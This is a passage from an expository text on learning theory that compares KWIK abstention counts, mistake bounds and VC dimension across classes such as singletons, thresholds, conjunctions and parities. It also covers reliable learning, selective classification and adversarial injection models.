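The same bounds, n mistakes and 2^n − 1 abstentions, hold for *monotone disjunctions*, rules that are positive when at least one variable in some fixed set equals 1. An example is a screening rule that flags a payment if it shows any of certain warning signs. The bounds carry over because exchanging 0s and 1s in the inputs and swapping the two labels turns a disjunction into a conjunction. Sayedi and colleagues mention disjunctions as another class that is easy to learn when mistakes are allowed and hard when they are not.

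The adversary now starts with a payment that shows every sign and works down to payments that show fewer, and every payment should be flagged. Suppose there are twenty possible signs and a payment shows nineteen of them. A KWIK learner that has seen only the payment with all twenty must abstain, because the missing sign might be the only one that matters.

### Why refusals can reveal so little

When the manager approves a form, the assistant learns that he doesn't require any of the boxes left blank. When he refuses a form, the assistant learns that he requires at least one of the blank boxes, but not which.

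A form with k ticks satisfies 2^k of the 2^n monotone conjunctions on the full list, one for each subset of the ticked boxes. An approval leaves only those 2^k rules on the list, and a refusal removes them. With twenty boxes and ten ticks, an approval cuts the list from 1,048,576 rules to 1,024, while a refusal removes 1,024 rules and leaves more than 99.9% of the list.

Some refusals are more informative. If only one box is blank, a refusal proves that the manager requires it, which eliminates half of the list. If the adversary had begun with the twenty forms that have a single blank box, the assistant would have abstained twenty times and then known the rule. She would pick these forms if she could choose which to ask about, but the adversary presents them last, after she has abstained more than a million times.

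The mistake-bound learner avoids this because only wrong predictions count against it. Li and co-authors explain this in their 2011 version using a game tree, where the mistake-bound learner can hedge and the KWIK learner can't. Like a mistake tree, the game tree splits at each input into one branch for V⁺ and one for V⁻.

A mistake-bound learner errs on only one of the two possible labels, and its prediction determines which. Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm uses this by predicting so that a mistake leaves it with less to learn than a correct prediction would. When a KWIK learner abstains, the abstention counts whichever label is correct, so the environment can choose the label that leaves more to learn every time.

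The difference shows up in the recursion for the Littlestone dimension, which takes the smaller value of the two branches. For the KWIK number K of a finite class, the same reasoning gives K(V) = 0 if V has a single rule, and otherwise

K(V) = 1 + max over x in DIS(V) of max(K(V⁺), K(V⁻)).

Any input from the disagreement region splits a version space of N singletons into V⁺, which contains one rule, and V⁻, which contains the other N − 1. The Littlestone recursion takes the minimum, which is 0 because V⁺ has only one rule, so the Littlestone dimension is 1. The KWIK recursion takes the maximum, so K is one more than for N − 1 singletons. Since K = 0 for a single rule, K = N − 1 for N singletons.

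The game tree for singletons is thus one long path of refusals, with a branch at each step where an approval leaves only one possible rule. The adversary's order gives monotone conjunctions a path of the same shape because, as in the table above, exactly one surviving rule approves each form when it arrives.

Sayedi and colleagues state a condition that covers both classes. The condition is that every group of two or more rules in H has an input on which exactly one rule disagrees with all the others. The adversary can send that input and label it as the other rules do, which eliminates one rule, and repeat until one rule is left. Any class that meets the condition therefore forces |H| − 1 abstentions. For monotone conjunctions, the adversary can pick a rule with the fewest requirements in the group and send the form with only those boxes ticked, which no other rule in the group approves.

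Thresholds also meet the condition. The singletons, the monotone conjunctions on twenty boxes and the thresholds, with 2^20 rules each, all have a KWIK number of 1,048,575, but their mistake bounds are 1, 20 and 20 respectively. A class's KWIK number therefore doesn't determine its mistake bound.

### Whether a small chance of failure helps

The full KWIK definition allows a run to fail with probability δ, which the proofs above ignored. This doesn't let the assistant guess "refuse" on every form in the singleton problem, because δ limits the chance of making any wrong prediction during the whole run. A single guess of "refuse" is very rarely wrong, since if someone picked the manager's rule at random from the 2^20 singletons, the chance that he approves any given form would be less than one in a million. But the assistant may face all 1,048,576 forms, and if she guesses "refuse" on every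 one, she is certain to be wrong once.

Allowing a failure probability of δ doesn't help a deterministic learner here. Without noise, the target and the inputs determine whether the learner fails, so its failure probability on them is either 0 or 1. For any δ below 1, it must be 0.

A randomized learner can abstain slightly less often. Before the first form arrives, the assistant picks ⌊δ·2^n⌋ forms at random and assumes that the manager's approved form isn't among them. Whatever his rule is, this assumption is false with probability at most δ. She then uses enumeration on the remaining rules, which takes at most 2^n − ⌊δ·2^n⌋ − 1 abstentions. For twenty boxes and δ = 5%, this lowers the maximum number of abstentions by 52,428, to 996,147.

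No method does better than this. To see why, let N = 2^n, choose the target uniformly at random from the singletons, and present all N forms to the learner in a fixed order. A learner that fails with probability at most δ on every target also fails with probability at most δ on average over the targets.

With the learner's coin tosses fixed, let g be the number of the first N − 1 forms on which it would make a prediction instead of abstaining if every label it saw were "refuse". If it predicts "refuse" on a form, it fails when that form is the approved one. If it predicts "approve", it fails for every target later in the order, and there are at least as many of those targets as there are predictions from that point on, counting the "approve" itself. So the learner fails on at least g of the N possible targets.

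The average of g over the coin tosses can therefore be at most δN. Now suppose the approved form is the last in the order. The learner really does see nothing but refusals on the first N − 1 forms, and it abstains on N − 1 − g of them. On average, that is at least

(1 − δ)·2^n − 1

abstentions, and no bound that holds for every run can be lower than this average. For twenty boxes and δ = 5%, it comes to 996,146.2. Because abstentions come in whole numbers, the bound has to be at least 996,147, exactly what the randomized method achieves.

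The calculation for singletons also works for monotone conjunctions if the adversary sends the forms in order from fewest ticks to most. Whatever the manager's rule is, the first form he approves has exactly his requirements ticked. Until then the learner sees only refusals, and each form would be the first approval for exactly one of the 2^n rules.

Allowing a failure probability δ was more useful in the biased-coin problem, where the flips could be misleading and the number needed grew only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the singleton problem, every label is correct, but the learner lacks information about forms it hasn't seen. To abstain at most 1,000 times with twenty boxes, the assistant would have to accept a failure probability above 99.9%.

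## How many abstentions a hypothesis class requires

The recursion that gave the KWIK number of the singletons works for every finite class of yes/no rules, as long as the labels contain no noise. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved it in 2016, as the zero-mistake case of a more general formula. When only one rule is left, the Littlestone dimension and the KWIK number K are both 0. Otherwise,

Ldim(V) = 1 + max over x in DIS(V) of min(Ldim(V⁺), Ldim(V⁻))

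K(V) = 1 + max over x in DIS(V) of max(K(V⁺), K(V⁻)).

The second formula differs only in taking the larger of the two branches, because a KWIK learner cannot influence which label the adversary picks.

An adversary can force abstentions with far fewer rules than it needs to force the same number of mistakes. To force d mistakes, it needs a tree in which both branches stay deep at every split, because the learner's prediction determines which branch the adversary must take. Such a tree has 2^d leaves with a different rule at each, so forcing ten mistakes takes at least 1,024 rules. To force abstentions, the adversary needs only one deep branch at each split, because a single rule on the other branch is enough to leave the label undetermined. Eleven rules can therefore be enough to force ten abstentions, and 1,024 rules can force 1,023.

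### Even and lopsided splits

Zhang and Chaudhuri illustrate both kinds of tree with four thresholds. Suppose the manager's spending limit is $100, $200, $300 or $400. An adversary trying to force mistakes starts with a request for $300. Two of the limits allow it and two don't, so the adversary can contradict whatever the assistant predicts and still have two limits left to force a second mistake. An adversary trying to force abstentions starts with a request for $200, which only the lowest limit rules out. The assistant abstains and the manager approves the request, which leaves three limits. The assistant then has to abstain twice more, on requests for $300 and $400.

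A price on which N possible limits disagree splits them into a lower group and a higher group, each of which is again a set of thresholds. Splitting the limits evenly each time forces the most mistakes, and reduces 1,024 limits to one in ten steps. Removing one limit at a time forces the most abstentions, and takes 1,023 steps.

Suppose the limit is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and it is actually 1,024. The adversary sends requests for $2, $3, $4 and so on. When the request for $700 arrives, the assistant has seen the manager approve every price from $2 to $699, but she still has to ask, because the limit could be exactly $699. If the requests had arrived in the order of a binary search, starting with $513, she would have known the limit after ten abstentions.

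The VC dimension of this class is 1, its mistake bound is 10 and its KWIK number is 1,023, so it separates all three standards. Doubling the number of possible limits leaves the VC dimension at 1, but raises the mistake bound by 1 and the KWIK number by 1,024. The assistant's PAC guarantee doesn't change, and sixty random examples are still enough for ε = δ = 5%.

### The range of possible KWIK numbers

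Enumeration never abstains more than |H| − 1 times, so that is the most a finite class can require. There is also a minimum. If the adversary always chooses the label that more of the surviving rules give, at least half of them survive each abstention. It can therefore force at least log₂|H| abstentions. Halving makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, so for every finite class of yes/no rules

mistake bound ≤ log₂|H| ≤ KWIK number ≤ |H| − 1.

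The mistake bound and the KWIK number are equal only if both equal log₂|H|, so a class with no gap between them must contain exactly 2^K rules. The assistant's original list of four rules is the right size, but its KWIK number is three because some forms split the list three to one.

The same argument shows that no infinite class of yes/no rules has a finite KWIK number. Whenever an input splits an infinite version space, at least one side is infinite, and the adversary can choose that side every time. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, states this result for the *eluder dimension*, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, at each input, some rule disagrees with the target after agreeing with it on all earlier inputs. For yes/no rules, the eluder dimension equals the KWIK number. Singletons over infinitely many inputs can therefore still be learned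 with only one mistake, but the number of abstentions has no limit.

### Linear functions

When the output is a number, a single label can eliminate far more hypotheses, so a learner can become certain about an infinite class after a few abstentions.

Suppose a supplier charges a fixed unit price for each of n items, and the assistant has to state the total for each order. An order is a list x of n quantities, the unknown prices form a list w, and the total is the linear function w·x. An order for a chair and a lamp costs $150, and an order for a lamp and a desk costs $350. If the next order is for a chair, two lamps and a desk, she can answer $500 with certainty without knowing the price of any single item, because the order is the sum of the first two.

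In general, she can answer whenever the new order is a *linear combination* of orders whose totals she knows, meaning she can build it by multiplying those orders by numbers and adding the results. Combining the known totals in the same way gives the new total, whatever the unit prices are.

If the new order x is not such a combination, there is a list of price changes u that leaves every known total the same but changes the total of x. Since prices can be any numbers, including negative ones, w and w + u both fit her records but give different totals for x, so she has to abstain. Each abstention therefore adds an order that is linearly independent of the earlier ones. With n quantities per order, at most n orders can be linearly independent, so the KWIK number is n.

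The number of abstentions here is the dimension of the space that the inputs span, so it doesn't depend on the order in which they arrive. An adversary can repeat earlier inputs or present linear combinations of them indefinitely without causing another abstention.

A learner that guesses can't guarantee fewer than n mistakes either. On each independent order, many totals are still possible, so the adversary can always choose one the learner didn't predict.

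### Parities

A similar argument works for some yes/no rules. Suppose some of the 20 switches on a panel control a light. Flipping a connected switch reverses the light, and the light is off when all the switches are down. The learner sees which switches are up and has to say whether the light is on. The rule is a *parity*, which means the light is on when an odd number of connected switches are up. Any subset of the switches may be connected, so there are 2^20 possible rules, as many as there are monotone conjunctions of 20 variables.

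Suppose the light is on when only switches 1 and 2 are up, and off when only switches 2 and 3 are up. Then it must be on when only switches 1 and 3 are up. Switch 2 is up in both observations, so its effect cancels when the learner adds them *modulo 2* (keeping only whether each sum is odd or even). The learner can make this prediction without knowing whether switch 2 is connected.

As with the orders, the learner knows the answer if the new input is a sum of earlier ones, here modulo 2. Each abstention adds an input independent of the earlier ones, so the learner needs at most 20 abstentions. It needs all 20 if it is given the 20 inputs that have a single switch up. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) use this argument in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* to show that the eluder dimension of the parities on n bits is n.

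The adversary can't do better because every x in the disagreement region splits the version space exactly in half. For each such x, there is a set of switches u such that reversing their connections changes the answer on x but no earlier answer. This reversal turns every surviving rule that outputs "on" for x into a surviving rule that outputs "off", and vice versa. Both labels therefore leave the same number of rules, so taking the maximum over the labels gives the same result as taking the minimum.

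Li, Foster and colleagues asked whether every class with a small eluder dimension is an ordinary linear model with some increasing function applied to its output. Parities, which are linear only in arithmetic modulo 2, are a counterexample. Writing the parities on n bits in that form requires at least 2^(n/2) − 1 features. For 20 bits, that is 1,023 features, although 20 abstentions are enough to learn the parities.

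### Short lists of requirements

A class can also have a manageable KWIK number because it is small. Suppose the assistant knows that the manager requires at most two of the twenty boxes on the form. There are then 211 possible rules, of which one has no requirements, 20 have one and 190 have two. Enumeration therefore abstains at most 210 times.

The adversary can force all 210 abstentions in the same way as for the full class, by sending the forms with at most two ticks in order from fewest ticks to most. Sayedi and colleagues gave a condition for when |H| − 1 abstentions are unavoidable. The condition covers every group of rules within a class, so if the monotone conjunctions meet it, every smaller class of them does too.

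At a hundred new forms a day, the assistant would finish asking in a little over two days, compared with almost 42 years if the manager could require any combination of boxes. This advantage shrinks quickly as the limit on requirements rises. With at most three requirements, there are 1,351 rules and the KWIK number is 1,350. If the form has forty boxes and the limit is two requirements, the KWIK number is 820.

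Halving makes at most seven mistakes on the 211 rules, because 211 is less than 2^8, and an adversary can force all seven. The gap between seven mistakes and 210 abstentions is still large, but an office could handle 210 questions.

### Classes compared

The first five classes in this table have the same number of rules.

| Hypothesis class | Rules | VC dimension | Mistake bound | KWIK number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
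| Singletons on 20-bit inputs | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Thresholds with 2^20 cut-offs | 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Monotone conjunctions of 20 variables | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Parities of 20 variables | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All possible rules on 20 inputs | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Monotone conjunctions of at most 2 of 20 variables | 211 | 6 or 7 | 7 | 210 |
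| Linear functions of 20 variables | infinitely many | not defined for numerical outputs | 20 | 20 |

Neither the number of rules nor the VC dimension determines the KWIK number. Monotone conjunctions and parities have the same values in every column except the last, where one has the lowest possible value and the other the highest.

A class can have no gap between its KWIK and mistake bounds and still be hard to learn. The class of all possible rules on 20 inputs has a small KWIK number only because there are so few inputs. The label of one input gives no information about the others, so the same class on all 20-bit inputs would require 1,048,576 abstentions, one for each input, and an adversary could force as many mistakes. Parities on 20-bit inputs require only 20 abstentions, because each label the learner receives helps determine the labels of many inputs it hasn't seen.

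### What makes a class expensive

An adversary can force a learner to abstain m times if the class contains m rules that each differ from the target on exactly one of m inputs, with a different input for each rule. The adversary sends these inputs in any order with the target's labels. When an input arrives, the rule that differs from the target on it is still in the version space, so the learner abstains. The largest such m is the *star number* of the class, a measure from the theory of active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. It is, in effect, the size of the largest copy of the singletons inside the class.

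Monotone conjunctions of 20 variables can force at least 184,756 abstentions, one for each input with exactly ten true variables. For each of these inputs, the conjunction of its ten true variables accepts it and rejects the other inputs of this kind. The conjunction of all 20 variables rejects all of them. If that is the target, the learner must abstain on each input, because the negative labels it has already seen are consistent with either label for the next one.

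Thresholds require many abstentions for a slightly different reason. Their star number is only 2, because a rule that disagrees with the target at one price also disagrees at every price between there and the target's limit. Only the two prices on either side of that limit can have a rule that disagrees with the target there and nowhere else. But if the prices arrive in the right order, each one eliminates a single limit and leaves the next limit to disagree with the target on the next price. The *threshold dimension* of a class is the length of its longest chain of this kind.

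Li, Foster and colleagues proved that a class of yes/no rules with a large KWIK number must contain one of these two patterns. If neither pattern in the class has more than s rules, the KWIK number is at most 4^s. A KWIK number of a million therefore requires a pattern of at least ten rules.

The proof takes a sequence of inputs that forces as many abstentions as possible. For each input, some rule agrees with the target on all earlier inputs and disagrees with it on that one. The rule may agree or disagree with the target on later inputs. The proof represents each input as a point and joins every pair of points with a line. The line is red if the rule for the earlier input agrees with the target on the later input, and blue if it doesn't. A group of points joined only by red lines is a copy of the singletons, and a group joined only by blue lines is a chain of thresholds. Ramsey's theorem,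 a standard result in combinatorics, guarantees that any 4^s points include s whose connecting lines all have the same color.

The largest copy of singletons or thresholds in a class can be much smaller than the class's KWIK number. Using a random construction, Li, Foster and colleagues showed that for every N there is a class with KWIK number N in which both patterns have at most on the order of log N rules. So finding a large copy of either pattern shows that a class requires many abstentions, but failing to find one doesn't show that it requires few.

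The mistake bound of an infinite class indicates which pattern forces the abstentions. A long chain of thresholds forces mistakes as well as abstentions, so a class with a finite mistake bound cannot contain arbitrarily long chains. Hanneke showed that no infinite class has both a finite Littlestone dimension (the optimal mistake bound) and a finite star number. An infinite class with a finite mistake bound must therefore contain copies of the singletons of every finite size.

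### Numerical and noisy outputs

In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh asked whether hypothesis classes have a "dimension" that determines how hard they are to KWIK-learn, as the VC dimension does for PAC learning. For noise-free yes/no problems, the recursion gives such a dimension exactly.

It also extends to numerical outputs without noise, if "disagreement" means that no single prediction would be within ε of the values that all the surviving rules give. That setting lacks a simple account of which classes require many abstentions. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for numerical outputs, doesn't quite provide one. At scale ε, it counts the inputs on which some rule differs from the target by more than ε, although the squares of that rule's earlier differences add up to at most ε². For linear functions of n variables with weights of length at most R, it is on the order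 of n·log(R/ε), while a noise-free KWIK learner needs only n abstentions. The eluder dimension is larger because it allows rules that fit the earlier outputs only approximately, and a small discrepancy on old inputs can become a large one on a new input.

Small changes to a numerical class can also greatly increase the number of abstentions it requires. A *ReLU* function computes w·x + b and replaces any negative result with zero. It has only one more parameter than a linear function of the same inputs. Li, Foster and colleagues show that one can choose w and b so that the function is zero on the unit sphere except in a small cap around a chosen point. The number of separate caps that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the class contains an exponentially large copy of the singletons. If the target is zero everywhere, a learner that must be accurate to less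 than half the peak value in these caps has to abstain at the center of every cap. The learner can't use the linear dependence that made the supplier's prices easy to learn, because an output of zero shows only that w·x + b wasn't positive.

The result about singletons and thresholds doesn't carry over directly either. Li, Foster and colleagues give an example with N inputs and N rules, where the target is zero everywhere. Rule j outputs 0 before input j, ε at input j and 0.99ε afterwards. This class looks like a chain of thresholds and has eluder dimension N, but the natural numerical versions of its star number and threshold dimension are only 2 and 1. The threshold dimension is small because a difference of 0.99ε is too small to count as a departure from the target. The star number is small because the same differences are too large. Its definition requires the squares of a rule's differences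 on all the other inputs to add up to at most ε², and two differences of 0.99ε exceed that limit. Li, Foster and colleagues left open how to repair the definitions.

Noise causes a more basic difficulty, because a noisy label usually doesn't eliminate any rule. If the learner could observe the biased coin's true probability of heads, it would need to abstain only once. Since it sees only flips, it has to keep abstaining on the same question until it has enough flips to estimate that probability by averaging. An exact count for noisy problems would have to account for how much evidence each label provides as well as which rules disagree, and the recursion can't account for the evidence.

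## Certainty when inputs are drawn at random

KWIK learning is stricter than PAC learning because an adversary may choose the inputs and the learner may never give a wrong answer. To see which difference forces many abstentions, we can keep the ban on wrong answers but draw the inputs from a fixed distribution D, as in PAC learning. The assistant still abstains exactly when a form falls in her disagreement region. Her chance of abstaining on the next form is therefore the probability that D assigns to that region, called the region's *mass*.

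### One approved form

In the singleton example, suppose all 2^n forms are equally likely. After m refusals, at least 2^n − m forms are still new to the assistant. As before, she must abstain on each of these while two or more remain, so her chance of abstaining on the next form is at least 1 − m/2^n. With twenty boxes and 1,000 refusals, this bound is about 99.9%.

A PAC learner needs no examples here, because the rule "refuse everything" is wrong on only one form in 1,048,576. A learner that must output a singleton can choose any of them, since two singletons differ on only two forms.

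Drawing the forms at random only halves the number of questions the assistant asks, on average. If we ignore repeats, the approved form is equally likely to appear anywhere in the order, so she can expect to ask about roughly half of the forms before she finds it. That is about 524,000 questions, compared with 1,048,575 in the worst case. Since she still needs so many questions without an adversary, the ban on errors must be what makes this class hard to learn.

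### A spending limit

For thresholds, by contrast, the chance that the assistant abstains after m random requests is at most 2/(m + 1). She is unsure only about prices between the highest one the manager has approved and the lowest one he has refused. The next request falls in that gap only if it is the highest approved or the lowest refused of all m + 1 requests. Since all the requests come from the same distribution, each of those two has a 1/(m + 1) chance of being the last to arrive.

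Adding this up over T requests gives an expected total of at most

1 + 2(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≤ 2 ln T + 1.

That is about 14 abstentions in the first 1,000 requests and 28 in the first million. The bound holds for every distribution of prices, including ones she knows nothing about, even if the limit can be any real number. The adversary caused the high number of abstentions here.

This table compares the two classes over a million requests. The singletons are defined on forms with twenty boxes, and all forms are equally likely in the random case. There are 2^20 possible spending limits. Figures for random inputs are averages, except for the figure of one mistake.

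| Inputs | Wrong answers | Singletons | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | allowed | at most 1 mistake | at most 15 mistakes |
| Adversarial | allowed | 1 mistake | 20 mistakes |
| Random | forbidden | about 446,000 abstentions | at most 28 abstentions |
| Adversarial | forbidden | 1,000,000 abstentions | 1,000,000 abstentions |

With finitely many possible limits, thresholds are hard to learn only when an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner is also forbidden to make mistakes. If the limit can be any real number, the adversary can force unlimited mistakes even when they are allowed, as the bisection argument showed.

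A class with a large KWIK number must contain a sizeable copy of the singletons or a sizeable chain of thresholds, but only the singletons still force many abstentions when the inputs are random. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem of Hanneke's that makes this precise by describing the best guarantee an error-free learner can give for all distributions at once. The guaranteed number of abstentions over T rounds grows more slowly than T exactly when the star number s is finite, and it is then at most s log T. Thresholds have s = 2, which fits the calculation above. For the singletons on twenty boxes, s is over a million, so the bound is not useful until T is far larger than that.

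### Reliable and useful learning

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied error-free learning from random examples twenty years before the KWIK paper. Their learner outputs a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is *reliable* if every "yes" and every "no" is correct. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require the learner to be *probably almost always useful*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the distribution D. The learner must meet both requirements in polynomial time for every distribution and every target in the class.

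If the class is small, the assistant can do this by PAC learning to a much higher accuracy than usual. She collects enough examples that every rule left on her list has error at most ε/|H|. There are at most |H| such rules, so the forms on which any of them is wrong make up at most ε of the traffic. The rules agree on all other forms, so she can answer those. By the earlier PAC calculation, (|H|/ε) ln(|H|/δ) examples are enough.

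Rivest and Sloan keep the class small by adding a teacher, who breaks a complicated rule into steps and teaches one step per lesson. Their example is the American tax rule for who counts as a dependent, which they simplify to seven steps. One step is "my child or my parent", another is "under 19 or in college", and later steps combine earlier ones. Each step joins two conditions with "and" or "or", so the number of candidates for a step is only polynomial in the size of the problem.

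In each lesson, the learner keeps every candidate that fits. A lesson's examples don't include the values of the earlier steps, so the learner discards any example on which its candidates for an earlier step disagree. It knows those values for certain on the examples it keeps.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the final program is reliable and probably almost always useful for any distribution and any rule that the teacher can write as a Boolean circuit. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can even PAC-learn all polynomial-size circuits without the lessons. When the final program abstains, it can also identify the step that made it abstain, so the learner could ask for more examples of that step.

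### Kivinen's lower bounds

Without a teacher, even simple classes can require prohibitively many examples. In *Learning reliably and with one-sided error* (1995; preliminary version 1989), Kivinen showed that no learner can reliably and usefully learn monotone conjunctions from polynomially many examples. His bounds still hold if the learner may, with low probability, output a program that makes mistakes.

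The copy of the singletons inside the conjunctions shows why. Suppose the manager requires all twenty boxes, and the forms are drawn uniformly from the 184,756 that have exactly ten ticks. As shown earlier, the assistant has to abstain on each of these forms until she has seen it. Because some forms repeat, she needs about 553,000 examples to bring her abstention rate down to 5%, whereas a PAC learner with ε = δ = 5% needs 338.

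That distribution is contrived, but Kivinen's thesis, *Problems in Computational Learning Theory* (1992), reports that the number of examples stays high under the uniform distribution too, where every form is equally likely. For conjunctions, a short calculation confirms this. If the manager requires every box, the assistant can be sure he will refuse a form only if she has seen him refuse one with all the same ticks, and possibly more. For two random forms with n boxes, the chance that the second has every tick on the first is about (3/4)^n, because each box meets this condition with probability 3/4. After m examples she can answer at most a fraction m·(3/4)^n of forms on average. With a hundred boxes, she needs more than 1.5 trillion examples to answer half of them, although always predicting refusal would be wrong on only one form in 2^100.

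Kivinen also showed that no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles in two or more dimensions. A two-dimensional rectangle is a rule such as "approve if the price is in this range and the delivery time is in that range".

Suppose the manager approves anything up to $100 that arrives within ten days. Half the requests are within both limits. The other half exceed both, and among these the faster options always cost more. When one of these requests comes in, the assistant must consider a rule whose ranges extend just far enough to include it. Every other request over the limits is either more expensive or slower, so this rule excludes them and fits every label so far. If prices and delivery times vary continuously, she will abstain on half of all requests, however many she has already seen. The class is still easy to PAC learn because its VC dimension is only 4.

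### How often a learner that is never wrong can answer

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) gave a more general account in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their learner sees m random labeled examples and then either classifies or rejects each new input. *Coverage* is the probability that it classifies a new input, and *perfect* learning means that it is guaranteed to make no errors.

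Their Theorem 7 shows that no perfect learner has higher coverage than one that answers whenever all hypotheses in its version space agree. The proof adapts the argument for KWIK by choosing a distribution that gives the disputed input positive probability. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) applies this result to examples that arrive one at a time, where the best possible coverage in any round is 1 minus the mass of the disagreement region.

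For a finite class and any distribution, their Theorem 8 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a coverage of at least

1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

If there are fewer inputs than rules, the number of inputs replaces |H|. The corresponding PAC bound on the error is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, so the bound for certainty has the class size where the PAC bound has its logarithm. With a thousand candidate rules and δ = 1%, the assistant needed 231 examples for an error of at most 5%. By this theorem, it needs 13,956 to be certain on 95% of requests.

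The two bounds differ because the learners have different numbers of ways to fail. A PAC learner has to eliminate every bad rule, of which there are at most |H|. A perfect learner has to avoid every bad version space, meaning one whose rules all agree on less than a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. A version space can be any subset of H, and there are 2^|H| subsets. Each bad one remains consistent with m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the total chance of failure is at most 2^|H|·e^(−εm). Taking logarithms turns 2^|H| into |H| ln 2.

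For some classes this count is far too pessimistic. With 1,024 possible spending limits, the assistant's average chance of abstaining drops below 5% after 40 examples. But no bound in terms of |H| alone can do much better, because of the singletons. El-Yaniv and Wiener place most of the probability on one input that tells the learner nothing and spread the rest evenly over |H| rare inputs, one per rule. Their Corollary 13 shows that, for δ up to 1/4, the coverage then has a chance of at least δ of being no more than

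1 − (|H| − (16/3) ln(1/(1 − 2δ)))/(8m),

or zero if that is negative. With a thousand rules and a thousand examples, the learner has at least a 25% chance of still rejecting more than 12% of inputs.

### Straight lines and the shape of the data

Infinite classes can be much worse. Theorem 14 concerns *linear classifiers*, which in the plane separate positive from negative points with a straight line and have VC dimension 3. El-Yaniv and Wiener draw the points uniformly from two circular arcs that bulge toward each other, with the true line passing between them. A perfect learner then has zero coverage after any finite number of examples.

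The arcs are chosen so that a line touching one arc at any point leaves the entire other arc on its far side. Shifting that line slightly cuts off the point it touched, along with a tiny piece of the arc around it. For any new point, then, some line fits all the earlier labels but gives this point the opposite of its arc's label. The learner can never rule out such a line, so it has to reject every new point. Here too, the arcs contain an unlimited copy of the singletons.

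Data that form ordinary clusters are less troublesome. If the inputs come from a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters in d dimensions, Corollary 33 gives linear classifiers a coverage of at least

1 − O((log m)^(d²)/(m·δ^((d+3)/2)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof relies on the fact that only the outermost points of each label restrict where the separating line can go. In a Gaussian cloud of m points, the expected number of outermost points grows only as (log m)^(d−1), so a few examples determine the whole version space. On the arcs, every point is an outermost point.

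The bound is useful for very small d but weakens quickly as d grows. Ignoring the constants and δ, it limits the rejection rate to about 4% after a million examples in two dimensions. In three dimensions, (log m)^9 is about 18 billion for the same m, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem can't rule out that a learner would reject everything in that case, but it doesn't show that one would.

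### When the test inputs change

These coverage guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution D as the examples. If the distribution changes, a perfect learner still makes no errors, because whether the surviving rules agree on an input does not depend on D. But its coverage may fall to zero, because the new inputs could all lie in its disagreement region.

Goldwasser and co-authors proposed a compromise in 2020 called *PQ-learning*. The learner trains on labeled examples from a distribution P, then classifies inputs from another distribution Q, which may be completely different. It may look at unlabeled examples from Q first, and it may reject inputs instead of classifying them. It must make few errors on Q while rejecting few inputs from P. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) notes that this is provably impossible without both the unlabeled examples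 and the option to reject.

The singletons show why the learner needs both a look at the new requests and the option to reject. Suppose the assistant has trained on a uniform P and seen only refusals. She has to answer on nearly every form to avoid rejecting too much of P, and "refuse" is the sensible answer. If her colleagues then discover the approved form and send only that, she will be wrong every time. If she looked at a batch of the new requests first, she would notice that they all used a form she had never seen. She could then reject that form while still answering on almost all of P. Without the option to reject, she would notice the change but still have to guess.

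### Adversarial inputs among random ones

A learner often cannot see its inputs in advance. In the model of Goel and colleagues, the learner receives either a random input from D or one injected by an adversary in each round, and is not told which. The target function labels every input. The learner is penalized for wrong answers on any input, but for abstentions only on random ones.

If abstentions on injected inputs are not counted, the adversary loses most of its power over thresholds. It can still send prices from the assistant's gap as often as it likes, but questions about those prices are not counted, and the honest answers only narrow the gap. The adversary can decide when the random prices appear but not what they are, so the 2/(m + 1) argument still works if m counts only the random prices. Proposition 4.1 therefore gives no mistakes and at most 2 log T abstentions on random inputs,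 however many inputs the adversary injects.

Requiring certainty still fails for classes with a large star number. Goel and colleagues consider a rule that approves prices in up to d separate ranges. Suppose there are two ranges and requests almost never fall in one of them. A learner that must be certain has to abstain on all new prices, since any of them could lie in the range it hasn't found. A learner that may make mistakes can instead compare each price with its nearest labeled neighbors on either side, answer if their labels match, and abstain otherwise. Each mistake reveals two more boundaries between approval and refusal, and d ranges have only 2d boundaries, so the learner makes at most d mistakes. On random inputs, it abstains on the order of d log T times.

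The main algorithm extends this to any class of finite VC dimension d, provided the learner knows the input distribution D. Starting with k = d, it tracks ρ_k, the probability that the version space shatters k fresh random inputs. ρ_1 is the mass of the disagreement region.

When an input arrives, the algorithm computes the value ρ_k would take under each label. If both labels would leave at least 60% of ρ_k, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least 40% of ρ_k. Once ρ_k falls to T^(−k), the algorithm reduces k by one. After finishing with k = 1, it predicts only when all hypotheses in the version space agree on the label.

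The learner rarely abstains on random inputs. If many of them left ρ_k large under both labels, the version space would often shatter k + 1 random inputs, which the previous stage has already made unlikely. Theorem 5.1 shows that, in expectation, the learner makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d random inputs. For a class of VC dimension 10, that is at most 60 expected abstentions, regardless of the length of the run.

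On the singletons under the uniform distribution, the algorithm behaves like the assistant who always refuses. It predicts "refuse" because a refusal leaves nearly all of the disagreement among the rules, while an approval would leave only one rule and so no disagreement. It makes at most one mistake and avoids nearly half a million abstentions in a million requests.

The problem is harder when D is unknown, and the known guarantees cover fewer classes. For classes of VC dimension 1, Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that makes on the order of √(T log T) mistakes and counted abstentions in total. For rectangles in d dimensions, the bound is d times larger. Even that is a small fraction of a long run, whereas a learner that may never be wrong can keep abstaining on half of all requests.

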